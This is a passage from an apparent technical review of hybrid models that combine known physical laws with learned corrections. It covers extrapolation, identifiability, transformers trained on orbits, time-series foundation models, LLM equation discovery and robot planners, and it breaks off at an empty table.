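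Suppose an engineer takes eleven evenly spaced measurements at efforts from 0.2 to 4, with a typical error of 0.01, and fits the model without a discrepancy term. The best fit is θ = 0.563, with a 95 percent interval from 0.560 to 0.565, and the true value is far outside it. A hundred times as many measurements would make the interval ten times narrower, but it would still be centred on roughly the same wrong value.

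The fitted value, though wrong, gives better predictions than the true one because it makes up for some of the missing friction. At an effort of 6, the real output is 3.0. The model predicts 3.4 with the fitted value and 3.9 with the true one.

Adding δ repairs the fit, but a change in δ can exactly offset a change in θ, as with the rabbits' birth rate in the predator-prey example, so the data can't separate the two. This doesn't affect predictions within the training range. Outside it, predictions depend on how the fit is split between the built-in term and δ, because the built-in term continues as a straight line while δ continues in a way that depends on its architecture. The table gives forecasts at an effort of 6 from three models that all match the real machine exactly up to an effort of 4.

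| θ | δ at an effort of 4 | Forecast if δ stays at that value | Forecast if δ fades to zero | Forecast if δ continues in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (true) | −0.43 | 3.47 | 3.90 | 3.07 |
| 0.56 | −0.07 | 3.29 | 3.36 | 3.07 |
| 0.45 | 0.37 | 3.07 | 2.70 | 3.07 |

Beyond the data, a tanh network that has levelled off at the edge keeps δ at its last value. A Gaussian process, the usual statistical model for δ, normally returns to zero, and a ReLU network continues in a straight line. Using the true efficiency gives the worst forecast in two of these three cases and no advantage in the third.

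Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that adding a discrepancy term made predictions correct within the range of the data, but they recovered the true parameter only when they also supplied realistic knowledge about the discrepancy. An engineer might know, for example, that friction losses become negligible at very low effort, so θ must equal the initial slope of the output curve, which is 0.65.

### Why a poor equation can still help

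A wrong built-in equation can still be much better than none. Levine and Stuart gave a hybrid the Lorenz equations for heated air, but set the heating parameter below its true value of 28 by a fraction ε, so ε = 0.2 made it 20 percent too low. The learned term had to correct the error. In another test, the error was a random smooth function of the state that affected all three equations. Levine and Stuart scored each model by how long its forecast ran before the gap to the true path reached 5 percent of the state's typical size.

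The uncorrected equations did badly even when ε was very small. For small and moderate errors, the hybrids forecast accurately for much longer than the uncorrected equations or a black box. They lost their advantage over the black box only when the missing part was larger than the built-in part, and beyond that point the black box could do better. At ε = 2, for instance, the built-in parameter was −28 instead of 28.

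A theorem in the same paper helps explain this. It covers learned terms that are weighted sums of fixed functions, trained on one noise-free recording of length T. With high probability, the extra error from using a finite recording is at most about C/√T, so halving this bound requires a recording four times as long. The constant C grows with the size of the missing term, which for a black box is the entire vector field. A hybrid should therefore need less data unless its equation is so bad that the correction is as large as the vector field.

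Both the theorem and the experiments concern states that the system visits regularly. The experiments show that a model with an imperfect built-in equation needs less training data than a black box, but they do not test extrapolation, because the training recordings covered the whole Lorenz attractor and the test forecasts started on it. In continuous time, the black box performed as well as the model with the built-in equation when it had longer recordings.

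Meir and colleagues tested extrapolation on their simulated rod, using a hybrid model based on the equation for a weight on a string. They trained the models on turning forces from 10 to 12 and tested them on forces up to 13.5. Within the training range, the hybrid and a neural ODE had similar errors, and the string equation alone did worst. Beyond that range, every model's error grew, but the hybrid's grew less than the neural ODE's and remained the smallest.

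They attribute the string equation's poor result to incomplete physics. But this equation has the right form for a rod, so the error must come from the network that estimated a length and mass for each recording. The hybrid's advantage may also have little to do with its gravity term. The turning force multiplies the output of the hybrid's correction networks rather than being one of their inputs, so at any given state, doubling the force doubles its effect, exactly as it does for the simulated rod. The neural ODE had to learn this proportionality from forces between 10 and 12. Comparing the hybrid with a black box that had the same multiplying structure would have shown how much the gravity term contributed.

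Meir and colleagues' other test concerned doses of propofol, an anaesthetic. The built-in equations came from a 1998 study of 24 healthy adults. A newer model, based on about 1,000 people of more varied age and weight, stood in for the real patients. They took the ages, weights and other details of 12,155 people from hospital records and used each model to choose doses. They left everyone over 60 or with a body mass index above 30 out of the training data.

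The black box's doses were the most accurate for patients like those in the training data. The hybrid's were the most accurate for patients who were older, heavier, or both. For patients who were both, the black box did worse than even the uncorrected 1998 equations. Those equations were based on data from volunteers aged 26 to 81, so for most of the older patients, only the networks were extrapolating in age. Part of the benefit of a built-in equation can therefore come from the other data that scientists used to develop it.

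### When the data disagree with the law

In these simulations, the researchers knew the true law. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) makes a similar comparison on real ships, where the law is in doubt. The researchers used hourly records of each ship's position and speed to predict the annual fuel use its owner reported. Their main results cover 2,443 yearly reports from dry bulk carriers, which transport goods such as coal and iron ore.

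According to the standard engineering calculation, the power needed to push a ship through water rises with the cube of its speed. A faster ship finishes the trip sooner, so its fuel use per trip rises only with the square of its speed. Sailing 10 percent slower should therefore cut the main engine's fuel use per trip by about 19 percent, if the engine's efficiency stays the same.

The study compared this engineering calculation with a regression that kept its form but estimated how the engine's efficiency varies with load. It also tested black-box models, many of them built from decision trees, and hybrids that applied a learned correction to the calculation or the regression. On reports from a later year, every fitted model predicted total fuel use to within a few percent, while the engineering calculation was 6.5 percent too high. No hybrid was more accurate than the same equation without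 the learned correction.

The models differed much more outside the training data. When they were trained on bulk carriers and tested on container ships, or the reverse, the engineering calculation with one or two fitted numbers had errors of only a few percent, and the black boxes did worst. Kasahara and colleagues then changed every speed at sea by the same percentage, testing changes from 20 percent slower to 10 percent faster. The black boxes predicted almost no change in fuel use, and the regression predicted a much smaller change than the engineering calculation did.

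The hybrids responded to speed exactly as their built-in equations did, because the learned correction never received speed, or anything calculated from it, as an input. When the researchers added speed to the correction's inputs, the correction learned part of the relation and weakened the hybrids' response to speed.

These differences could reverse a policy decision. Kasahara and colleagues weighed the value of the fuel and carbon saved by slowing bulk carriers against the cost of the extra time at sea. Slowing the ships by 5 or 10 percent brought a net benefit when they used the engineering calculation's estimate of how fuel use responds to speed, but a net loss when they used estimates from the black boxes or the unconstrained regression.

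They then tested whether extrapolation caused the weak responses, since decision trees predict a constant outside their training range. They replaced the reported fuel with the output of the engineering calculation and retrained the black boxes. The linear models recovered the cube law exactly and the trees came fairly close, so extrapolation could explain only a small part of the problem.

Errors in the data did not explain it either. Correcting speeds for ocean currents changed almost nothing. In simulations, giving each ship a lasting error of 15 percent in its drag and engine efficiency left the response to speed intact. The response weakened substantially only if efficient ships also sailed faster and this link was about four times as strong as an independent estimate, and even then the pattern was the opposite of the one in the real results.

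The data consistently favoured an efficiency curve that nearly cancels the cube law, which suggests that the regression's closely related terms had not made the fit unstable. Requiring the curve to be flat at 78 percent of full power, where engineers expect the best efficiency, restored the cube law's response to speed, although the data rejected that constraint. The restored response was also sensitive to a rough correction for waves, which cut the predicted saving from slowing down to about a third of its previous size.

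The engineering cube law is only a benchmark, because nobody observed the same ships under the imposed speed changes, and some evidence contradicts it. When the researchers withheld the slowest or the fastest quarter of the bulk carriers, models with a fixed cube law predicted both quarters poorly, while models free to learn a flatter relation did considerably better. For container ships, however, the models tied to the law predicted the withheld quarters well. Kasahara and colleagues also cite a study of tankers by Adland and colleagues, which found that the cube law held near the ships' design speed but was too steep at the speeds they usually sailed.

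Keeping speed out of the correction stops misleading data from distorting the law, but if the law is wrong, accurate data can't fix it. The shipping records don't show which happened.

### Keeping the correction small

A stricter version of the size penalty on a UDE's network, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2021, is to use the smallest correction that fits the data. In the form that Wehenkel and colleagues give, the problem is to

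minimise ‖F_a‖ subject to dx/dt = F_e(x, θ) + F_a(x) for every recording

where F_e is the known law, F_a is the network and ‖F_a‖ is the network's overall size as a function.

Training starts with a guess at the parameters and an untrained network. A solver runs the combined equation, and the software compares the result with the recordings. The loss is the size of the correction plus a multiple of the mismatch with the recordings. Training raises that multiple in stages, so fitting the recordings takes priority and the size of the correction mainly decides between models that already fit.

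Choosing the smallest correction works well for a swing with friction. Over many swings, the swing passes through any given angle about as often in one direction as in the other, so changing the strength of gravity can't reproduce the effect of friction. The estimated rope length is therefore almost exactly right, and the network models the friction.

Now suppose the missing part is a spring at the pivot that pulls the swing back towards the centre. At small angles, the spring has the same effect as a shorter rope, so the rule assigns nearly all of the spring's pull to the rope length. The fit is excellent until somebody swings high enough that the spring's pull no longer grows with the angle in the same way as gravity's.

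In the machine example, choosing the correction with the smallest average square over the eleven measurements gives θ = 0.563, the same wrong value as before. This rule attributes as much of the data as possible to the law, so it recovers the true parameters only if the law can't reproduce the effects of what is missing.

As another safeguard, Meir and colleagues fixed the law's parameters before training the correction. They took the parameters from patient data in the propofol test and from an estimating network in the rod test. This keeps the correction from replacing the law during training, but the correction also has to make up for any error in the fixed parameters.

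### Training on conditions that the law can simulate

Expert augmentation, the method that Wehenkel and colleagues used to retrain their parameter estimator for new pendulum frequencies, has four steps:

1. Train a hybrid as usual, with a network that estimates the system's parameters from a short recording and another that corrects the law.
2. Freeze the law and the correction, and ask experts for a wider range of plausible parameter values.
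3. For each real recording, keep the estimated friction, draw a new frequency from the wider range, and run the hybrid to create an artificial recording.
4. Retrain only the estimator on the real and artificial recordings together, with an added penalty for misjudging the frequencies in the artificial ones.

The researchers tested this with two existing hybrid methods, including Yin's, on a simulated pendulum, an electrical circuit and a chemical reaction spreading across a surface. In the best cases, augmentation cut the error on new parameter values about a hundredfold. It also helped when the learned part was quite inaccurate. On the circuit, one method's parameter estimates were off by about 120 percent even in familiar conditions, but augmentation still improved its estimates and predictions in new conditions.

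Another test of augmentation used 21 videos of a real double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Friction slowed the motion during each video, so the models were trained on the last 16 seconds and tested on the faster motion of the first 12. The estimator had only a tenth of a second of motion from which to calculate the starting speeds. With augmentation, Yin's hybrid method predicted the faster motion better than the frictionless equations, a neural ODE or the same method without augmentation.

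The strong assumption that the learned correction holds in new conditions can fail to some extent. When the pendulum's friction also went outside its training range, the augmented models still did much better than the others, but their advantage faded if the change in friction dominated. Augmentation also assumes that the law holds across the wider range. If it fails there, the artificial recordings are wrong, and the estimator learns to interpret real recordings as if the law still held.

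### Can a model warn that it is failing?

The simplest warning is based on how far a new input is from the training data. Kasahara and colleagues used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data vary little. They flagged any input farther out than 95 percent of the training data, so about 5 percent of inputs like those in training would also be flagged.

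The distance check worked when a black box was applied to a different type of ship. It flagged 90 percent of the bulk carriers and all the container ships, and the black box's errors on them were large. But when every speed was raised by 10 percent, the check flagged only 5 percent of the black box's inputs, no more than for familiar data, even though the black box's predictions barely responded to speed. It flagged 22 percent for the constrained regression, which followed the engineering law much more closely. The check detects unfamiliar inputs, so it can miss a model's wrong response to familiar ones.

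Another common approach is to train several models from different random starts and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. This can show which parts of the learned term the data don't determine. But every hybrid in the group contains the same law, so their disagreement can't reveal an error in it. The models can also agree because they share an architecture. In the machine example, every model whose correction continues in a straight line predicts an output of 9.4 at an effort of 20, whatever its θ, but the real output is 6.5.

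Samadi and Schuppert tested how closely a warning score tracks accuracy. They withheld combinations of signals from their yes-or-no networks and also deliberately mislabelled a growing share of the training examples. Their score measures how undecided the training labels leave the final module. With 40 percent of the labels wrong, the score was at 98 percent of its maximum, but the networks still got 82 percent of correctly labelled test cases right. With 45 percent wrong, the score was only 2 percentage points higher, but accuracy fell to 63 percent. Accuracy varied more between training runs when the score was higher, so the score was a better guide to how predictable the accuracy was than to the accuracy itself.

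A hybrid can also help find errors in the law itself. *Latent State Space Extension for Interpretable Hybrid Mechanistic Models* does this by letting the parameters of the bacterial growth model change over time. A small set of hidden variables drives the changes, and a penalty keeps them near zero unless the data require them. To set the penalty, the modeller fits the hybrid to noisy artificial data generated by the growth model, which is then missing nothing needed to explain them, and raises the penalty until the parameters stop drifting.

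In a simulated run with little acetate, the parameters stayed nearly constant and the simple model fitted well. When about 0.4 grams per litre of acetate built up, several parameters drifted. For example, growth per gram of sugar appeared to fall, and the bacteria appeared to need more sugar to stay alive. The parameters that drifted were the ones acetate affects, so the drift showed which part of the model was wrong, although it did not reproduce the missing process. Over ten simulated datasets, the hybrid also forecast the next two hours better than the simple model.

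This warning appears only if the error already affects the data. A researcher with only low-acetate runs would see steady parameters and a good fit, and would have no reason to expect trouble in a run where acetate accumulates.

*Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) argues that no test of fit can rule out the possibility that a model's mechanism is wrong. Under the paper's strict definition, a model is well specified only if it contains the right causes and makes the right predictions. Tests of fit compare a model's output with observations, so a model that produces the right output through the wrong mechanism passes all of them.

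A model with the wrong equation can fit its data perfectly and still mispredict a new situation. A thin rod of length L, hung from one end, swings freely exactly like a weight on a string of length 2L/3, even at large angles. A modeller who fits the string equation to free swings will therefore find no error, however precise the measurements. But if the modeller then weighs the rod, enters its mass and predicts the effect of a push, the prediction will be wrong. The true angular acceleration from a turning force τ is 3τ/(mL²), but the string equation gives 2.25τ/(mL²), which is 25 percent too small.

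A flexible correction makes good fit even weaker evidence for the law, since it can hide the law's errors. To measure this, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues suggest generating artificial data from several different laws, fitting the hybrid model to each set and checking how far a law can differ from the built-in one before the model no longer fits. If the model fits data from a wrong law as well as data from the right one, its good fit to real data provides almost no support for the built-in law.

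They also recommend splitting real data along physical boundaries instead of at random. For the swing, this would mean training on free rides and testing on pushed ones. Cosmologists do something similar when they fit their standard model to light from the early universe and use it to predict how fast the universe is expanding today. The prediction disagrees with direct measurements, but a failed test does not identify the faulty part. Cosmologists still debate whether the disagreement reflects new physics or an unrecognised measurement error.

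## Do AI models trained on trajectories find the mechanism themselves?

If a network could learn the law from enough trajectories, nobody would need to build the law in. Planetary orbits are a good test because astronomers could predict them accurately before anyone knew the law behind them. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. A model that has learned only the ellipses can predict planets accurately, but it can't be used for other problems that involve gravity.

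### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the architecture behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that the model could predict a position the way a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

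To find out whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, they developed an *inductive bias probe*. The idea is to give a model a few examples of a new task and see how it fills in the rest. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities at one moment. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should treat two sequences alike if they end in similar states. The probe has five steps:

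1. Choose a random weighted sum of the state variables and calculate it for 100 sequences.
2. Retrain a copy of the transformer on those 100 examples, then use it to predict the sum for other sequences.
3. Repeat this with new sums until there are 100 retrained copies.
4. For many pairs of sequences, measure how similar the copies' predictions are.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the results.

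If the transformer extrapolated from the state, its predictions would be similar for the same pairs as the oracle's. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

In a second test, Vafa and colleagues retrained the transformer to predict force directly, using the planets of our solar system and supplying the true force at 1 percent of the points. The transformer predicted the force poorly at the other points, while an oracle that used only the two most similar known states predicted it well.

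They then retrained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The same procedure applied to the oracle's predictions returned Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. A simpler explanation may be that its predictions were too inaccurate for any short formula to fit, so the regression returned whatever happened to match the errors in each sample. Under either explanation, retraining had not produced a usable law of force.

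The test with simulated systems was also harder than it looks. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit, so the orbits contain almost no information about it. This can't explain the poor results for our own solar system, where the researchers scaled the forces along each orbit to a maximum of 1, which removes the mass. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the regression returned another nonsensical formula, F ∝ m₁/e^r.

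A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such models learn what they need to predict the next step rather than the full mechanism. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9 percent of the time. When the researchers retrained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. A model can therefore predict legal moves without knowing the whole board, just as it can predict an orbit without knowing the force.

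Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, but didn't say that the force values were forces. Most of the force predictions for the remaining times were poor, even though the models' training text contained plenty of physics. The test covered only five solar systems.

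### Three added assumptions

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the transformer had not learned the law and identified three assumptions it lacked.

The first is that nearby positions are similar. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In Vafa and colleagues' model, the best linear estimate of a bin's position from its numbers had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate the distance that the force depends on. Using fewer bins helps. In small experiments with sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Using the coordinates themselves instead of bins avoids the problem.

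With coordinates, however, errors built up over long forecasts, and predicted planets crashed into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the best noise level, the coordinate model forecast better than the bin model for every amount of training data they tried.

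With these two changes, the transformer predicted orbits accurately but still did not represent the force accurately. The remaining assumption is *temporal locality*, meaning that the next position depends only on the immediate past. Liu and colleagues imposed it by cutting the number of past positions the transformer could use from 100 to 2. They then used *linear probes*, which are regressions fitted to predict a quantity from the network's internal activations.

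| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |

With 100 positions, the transformer in effect fits an ellipse and continues it. Two positions are too few to do that, but they are enough for Newton's method. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

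where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass.

I think this result falls short of showing that the network learned the mechanism. Rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the two positions the network takes as input and the one it outputs. A linear probe may therefore find the force in almost any network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two, however the network does it.

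Liu and colleagues also gave every sun the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the earlier study, the suns' masses varied by a factor of ten. When the mass varies, two positions don't determine the next one, because the same two positions lead to different orbits around a light sun and a heavy one.

Temporal locality is the kind of assumption a neural ODE makes, and the network still has to learn the law itself. The training orbits stay between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the sun, so the data don't determine the force at 10 units. Liu and colleagues speculate that the model with two positions would extrapolate better to radically new situations, but they don't report testing this. They chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law is a second-order equation.

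### Copying from the past

A *time-series foundation model* trains on a huge collection of series, from electricity use to artificial waves. It then forecasts a new series from that series' recent values, called the *context*, without further training. Two examples are Chronos and TimesFM, the model that continued a polynomial as if it were a sine wave.

Chronos often forecasts chaotic systems by copying from earlier in its context. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) turns this into a simple algorithm that takes the last few values, finds the most similar earlier stretch, and copies what came after it. On 135 simulated chaotic systems, the algorithm forecast better than Chronos, TimesFM and four other foundation models, with about a millionth of Chronos's computation. It also did best on recordings of electronic circuits, with an average error of 0.083 compared with 0.111 for Chronos.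 On simulated turbulence, two of the foundation models were slightly more accurate.

Copying improves with a longer context because a close match becomes more likely. Zhang and Gilpin show that the error shrinks roughly as L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the context and d is the dimension of the attractor. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much context if d is 2, and eight times as much if d is 3. With short contexts, Chronos did better than copying, so it must also use other methods, such as continuing a trend.

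A forecast made by copying eventually repeats itself, unlike a chaotic system. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) introduces DynaMix, a model designed to reproduce long-run behaviour. It blends several small recurrent networks, in proportions that depend on the context and the current state. It has only about 10,000 parameters and was trained on 34 simulated systems. On 54 new systems, it matched the long-run behaviour better than Chronos and the other foundation models tested. For example, nearby paths in the Lorenz system separate at a rate of 0.87. The rate was 0.96 in DynaMix's forecast and 0.02 in Chronos's, which was nearly a repeating loop.

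DynaMix may seem to have learned how dynamical systems work in general, but later work by the same group suggests that these tests require much less. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, reduced it to one formula:

next state = c_next + α × (current state − c_near)

Here c_near is the point in the context closest to the current state, and c_next is the point that followed it. Suppose the current state is 2.1, the closest point is 2.0, and the context moved from there to 2.3. With α = 0, the forecast is 2.3, copied directly from the context. With α = 1, the forecast is 2.4, which is the current state plus the context's move of 0.3. If α is slightly above 1, nearby paths separate and the forecast can be chaotic.

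With α fixed at 1.006, a value estimated from other systems, this formula did about as well as models trained specifically on each context. Fitting α to minimise the error one step ahead usually gave a value below 1, so the forecasts of chaotic systems ended in loops. Fitting it to long-run statistics gave about 1.01. These results help explain why foundation models trained on short-range accuracy so often produce repeating forecasts.

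The formula does poorly where the context contains no information. In the Selkov model of cells breaking down sugar, neither α = 0 nor α = 1 gave the right motion from starting states far from the context. DynaMix forecast the motion correctly from some of those states, so its training on many systems must have added something that the formula lacks. But Hemmer and Durstewitz list tipping points among the cases where DynaMix has severe difficulties.

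### A change of regime

Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, tested whether transformers can predict a tipping point. They simulated a food chain in which a parameter K sets how much food the environment can support. The populations fluctuate chaotically when K is below 0.99976, and the predators eventually die out when it is higher. They gave the transformers K as an input and trained them on data from K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99.

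At K = 1, the transformers predicted that the fluctuations would continue. When Zhai and colleagues raised K further, the transformers predicted a collapse in 38 percent of runs, but on average not until K reached about 1.15. They almost never predicted one for a power grid or an optical system. Reservoir computers, which have about a thousandth as many trainable parameters, predicted the collapse in all three systems, close to the parameter value where it occurs.

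The reservoir computers had no built-in equation of the system either. Zhai and colleagues think the reservoir computers did better because a reservoir computer is a dynamical system, with a state that evolves from step to step, while a transformer maps a window of past values to the next one. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary recurrent networks also carry a state forward, and the ones Trede and colleagues trained missed the onset of chaos in the Lorenz system.

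Pretraining on simulated tipping points may help. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) describes TipPFN, a model trained on simulations of three kinds of bifurcation. It detected approaching transitions in systems it had not trained on, and remained competitive with other methods on a type of tipping absent from its training. But detecting an approaching transition is easier than forecasting what happens afterwards. *Position* (2026) also recommends adding simulated tipping points to the training data. As with climate models trained on warmer climates, this works only if the simulations are realistic.

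Regime changes also make forecasts less accurate in ordinary data. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three foundation models on traffic speeds, which can switch abruptly between free flow and congestion. The average error was about 3 miles per hour overall but reached 11 during these switches. The models' 90 percent prediction intervals contained the true speed as little as 55 percent of the time, so they understated how unreliable the forecasts had become.

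### Writing the law down

A language model can also write an equation as code, fit its constants to data and run it. As with SINDy, the equation then determines how the forecast extrapolates, but the language model can propose terms that aren't in a predefined library.

The approach works well on systems with known equations. *LLM-ODE* (2026) uses a language model to guide an evolutionary search for equations. On 91 systems, it did better than similar searches without a language model, and it recovered several four-variable systems where SINDy failed. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports a median extrapolation error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ on 63 systems. This is close to the limit of computer arithmetic, so the method must have found essentially the exact equation for at least half of them. On a second set of 59 systems, methods that did not choose their own data often fitted the recordings reasonably well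 but did much worse beyond them.

Language models may have memorized published equations, though. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 118 problems from current research and first asked models for the best published formula for each, without showing them any data. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 44 percent of the formulas, the most of any model tested.

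The models then proposed formulas for real data, and Huang and colleagues scored the formulas on withheld data. For some problems, the withheld data lay outside the range of inputs the models had seen. A score of 50 means a formula did as well as the best published one, and 100 is perfect. GPT-6 had the highest average, 51.3, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.9.

A better fit was hardly any evidence that a formula was more scientifically sensible. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one met more of the scientific requirements in only 53.6 percent of cases, counting ties as half. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. A scientist can find such a peak by reading or plotting the formula, which is much harder to do with a network's weights.

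To rule out memory as the explanation, Huang and colleagues also hid altered versions of the published laws in simulators and let the models choose which measurements to take. A model scores 50 for finding only the published part of a law and 100 for also finding all the added terms. GPT-6 averaged 72.5, but no other model exceeded 59. Weaker models often found formulas as good as the leading models' best but then submitted worse ones. Philipps and colleagues had the same difficulty choosing among their 10,000 trained UDEs.

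Worlds with invented physics are harder still. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), by Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, a language model explores one of 22 such simulated worlds by releasing test particles and observing their noisy paths. It then submits an explanation and a program that predicts the motion. The model passes if the program's squared error on new particles is below 10 percent of the variance in their motion and the explanation is nearly complete. The strongest models passed about half of the worlds. They consistently failed in worlds with hidden particles or extra dimensions, where the difficulty is again a missing state variable.

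Models succeeded least often when they had to find altered laws by exploring freely. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) counts a discovery only if the model gives the correct law and its experiments support it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7 percent of cases, and the other models listed never did. Claude Opus 5 gave the correct law in 16.7 percent of cases, but never with enough evidence to count as a discovery.

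## Can equations do the same for robots, agents and language models?

When a built-in equation improved extrapolation in the physical examples, four things were usually true:

- A few numbers that researchers could measure or estimate described the system's state, such as the angle and speed of a swing.
- Scientists knew the law, or a useful part of it, before they saw the data.
- They had a reason besides the good fit to expect the law to hold in the new conditions. The equations of air flow, for instance, stay the same when the sea warms.
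- The known part governed whatever changed. In the population example, a correct birth rate didn't help because crowding determined the forecast.

Three things could carry over to AI systems. The first is the technique of writing down the known part of an equation and learning the rest, which already works on some robots because they are physical systems. The second is the lesson that a model's assumptions determine its predictions outside the data, however well it fits the data. So far, only this lesson clearly carries over to language models. The third, which would be the most valuable, is a guarantee, or proven limit on what a system will do in new conditions.

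### Planning with a physics model

A robot's sensors measure or help estimate its position, joint angles and speeds, and the equations of motion for rigid bodies are centuries old. Engineers know much less about friction, air resistance and the contact between a foot and the ground.

Many robots use a model of their own motion to plan. Several times a second, the planner generates hundreds of command sequences, predicts where each would take the robot, and carries out the first command of the best one. Errors in the model build up along each predicted path, so the planner may choose a path that the robot can't follow.

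*RACER* (2026) describes such a planner for a racing robot with four legs that end in wheels. Its physics model treats the robot as a unicycle:

dx/dt = v cos φ

dy/dt = v sin φ

dφ/dt = r

Here x and y give the robot's position, φ is its heading, v its speed and r its rate of turn. A planner that assumes the robot moves exactly as commanded predicts that a speed of 3 metres per second and a turn of 1 radian per second will produce a circle with a radius of 3 metres. If the robot keeps that speed but turns at only 0.8 radians per second, the radius is 3.75 metres.

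A network learns this *residual*, the difference between the predicted and actual motion, and the planner adds it to the physics model's prediction. Without the residual, the robot finished laps only when its speed was capped at 1.5 metres per second, but with it the robot also finished every lap at higher caps. The physics alone was inadequate for fast corners, but the experiment included no black-box model, so we can't tell how much the physics contributed.

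A learned residual can carry over to a new controller. In *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026), a network learns the residual for a four-rotor drone, which includes air drag in fast flight and errors in the assumed mass, from flights under one controller. The researchers report that the residual also works well with other controllers if it depends only on the drone's state, the training flights are varied enough and the network isn't too complicated. Switching controllers is a fairly mild change, because it doesn't alter the drone's physics.

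### Unfamiliar loads

In *Generalizable and Fast Surrogates*, Habich, Mohammad and colleagues (2025) did include a black-box network. They recorded 15 minutes of random motion from a real soft robot arm, which bends at five joints when air pressure changes. The arm carried no load and its base was not tilted. They used the recording to fit the stiffness and friction in a physics model and to train a recurrent network, then tested the models with added weights and a tilted base.

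With a load of 200 grams and tilts of 45 to 90 degrees, the recurrent network's position error more than doubled, while a PINN stayed close to the physics model. This case meets all four conditions. The load and tilt change how gravity acts on the arm, which the equations describe, and they probably don't change the stiffness of the joints.

The PINN wasn't extrapolating, though, because every test condition was inside the region covered by its training. Habich and colleagues trained it without measurements, using the fitted physics model at collocation points that covered loads up to 250 grams and tilts up to 112.5 degrees. The PINN was slightly less accurate than the physics model it copied but up to 466 times faster, which made real-time planning possible. In nine control experiments, the average joint error was 1.3 degrees.

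The PINN also received the load and tilt as inputs, unlike the recurrent network, which couldn't have learned to use them from recordings with a single load and tilt.

An equation can predict badly when its parameters are out of date. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) used a rigid-body simulator to predict the motion of a simulated four-legged robot, then weakened the robot's motors or added a load without updating the predicting simulator. Even mild changes made its error climb steeply. A learned model that used the robot's recent motion did much better. The simulator's equations were still correct, since the same software generated the true motion, but its parameters no longer matched the robot.

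A hybrid can estimate such a change for itself. *Context-Aware Deep Lagrangian Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2025) does this for a robot arm with a network that combines the structure of rigid-body mechanics with information from recent motion. In fast movements with unseen loads of about 1, 2 and 3 kilograms (including the gripper), the network reduced tracking error by 28, 58 and 62 percent compared with a controller that ignored the load. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates as measurements arrive, reduced it by only 15, 34 and 36 percent. The test didn't compare the network with a black box.

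### Stairs and forward flight

Kotecha, Shirwatkar and Kolathaya (2026), in *Data-Driven Physics Embedded Dynamics with Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupeds*, compared structured and black-box models in the planner of a four-legged robot. Their *Lagrangian* networks have to obey the general equation for connected bodies:

M(q) d²q/dt² + C(q, dq/dt) dq/dt + G(q) = Bu + H(q, dq/dt)

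Here q contains the robot's position and joint angles, u contains the motor torques, and B assigns those torques to the joints. M describes how the robot's mass resists acceleration, C covers forces that arise from its motion, G is gravity, and H covers outside forces such as the push of the ground. Networks learn M, H and the potential energy, and C and G then follow by calculus.

The table gives the average reward in simulation, which mostly measures how well the robot keeps its balance and follows the commanded speed.

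| Model in the planner | Flat ground | Slopes | Rough ground | 12 cm stairs | 16 cm stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
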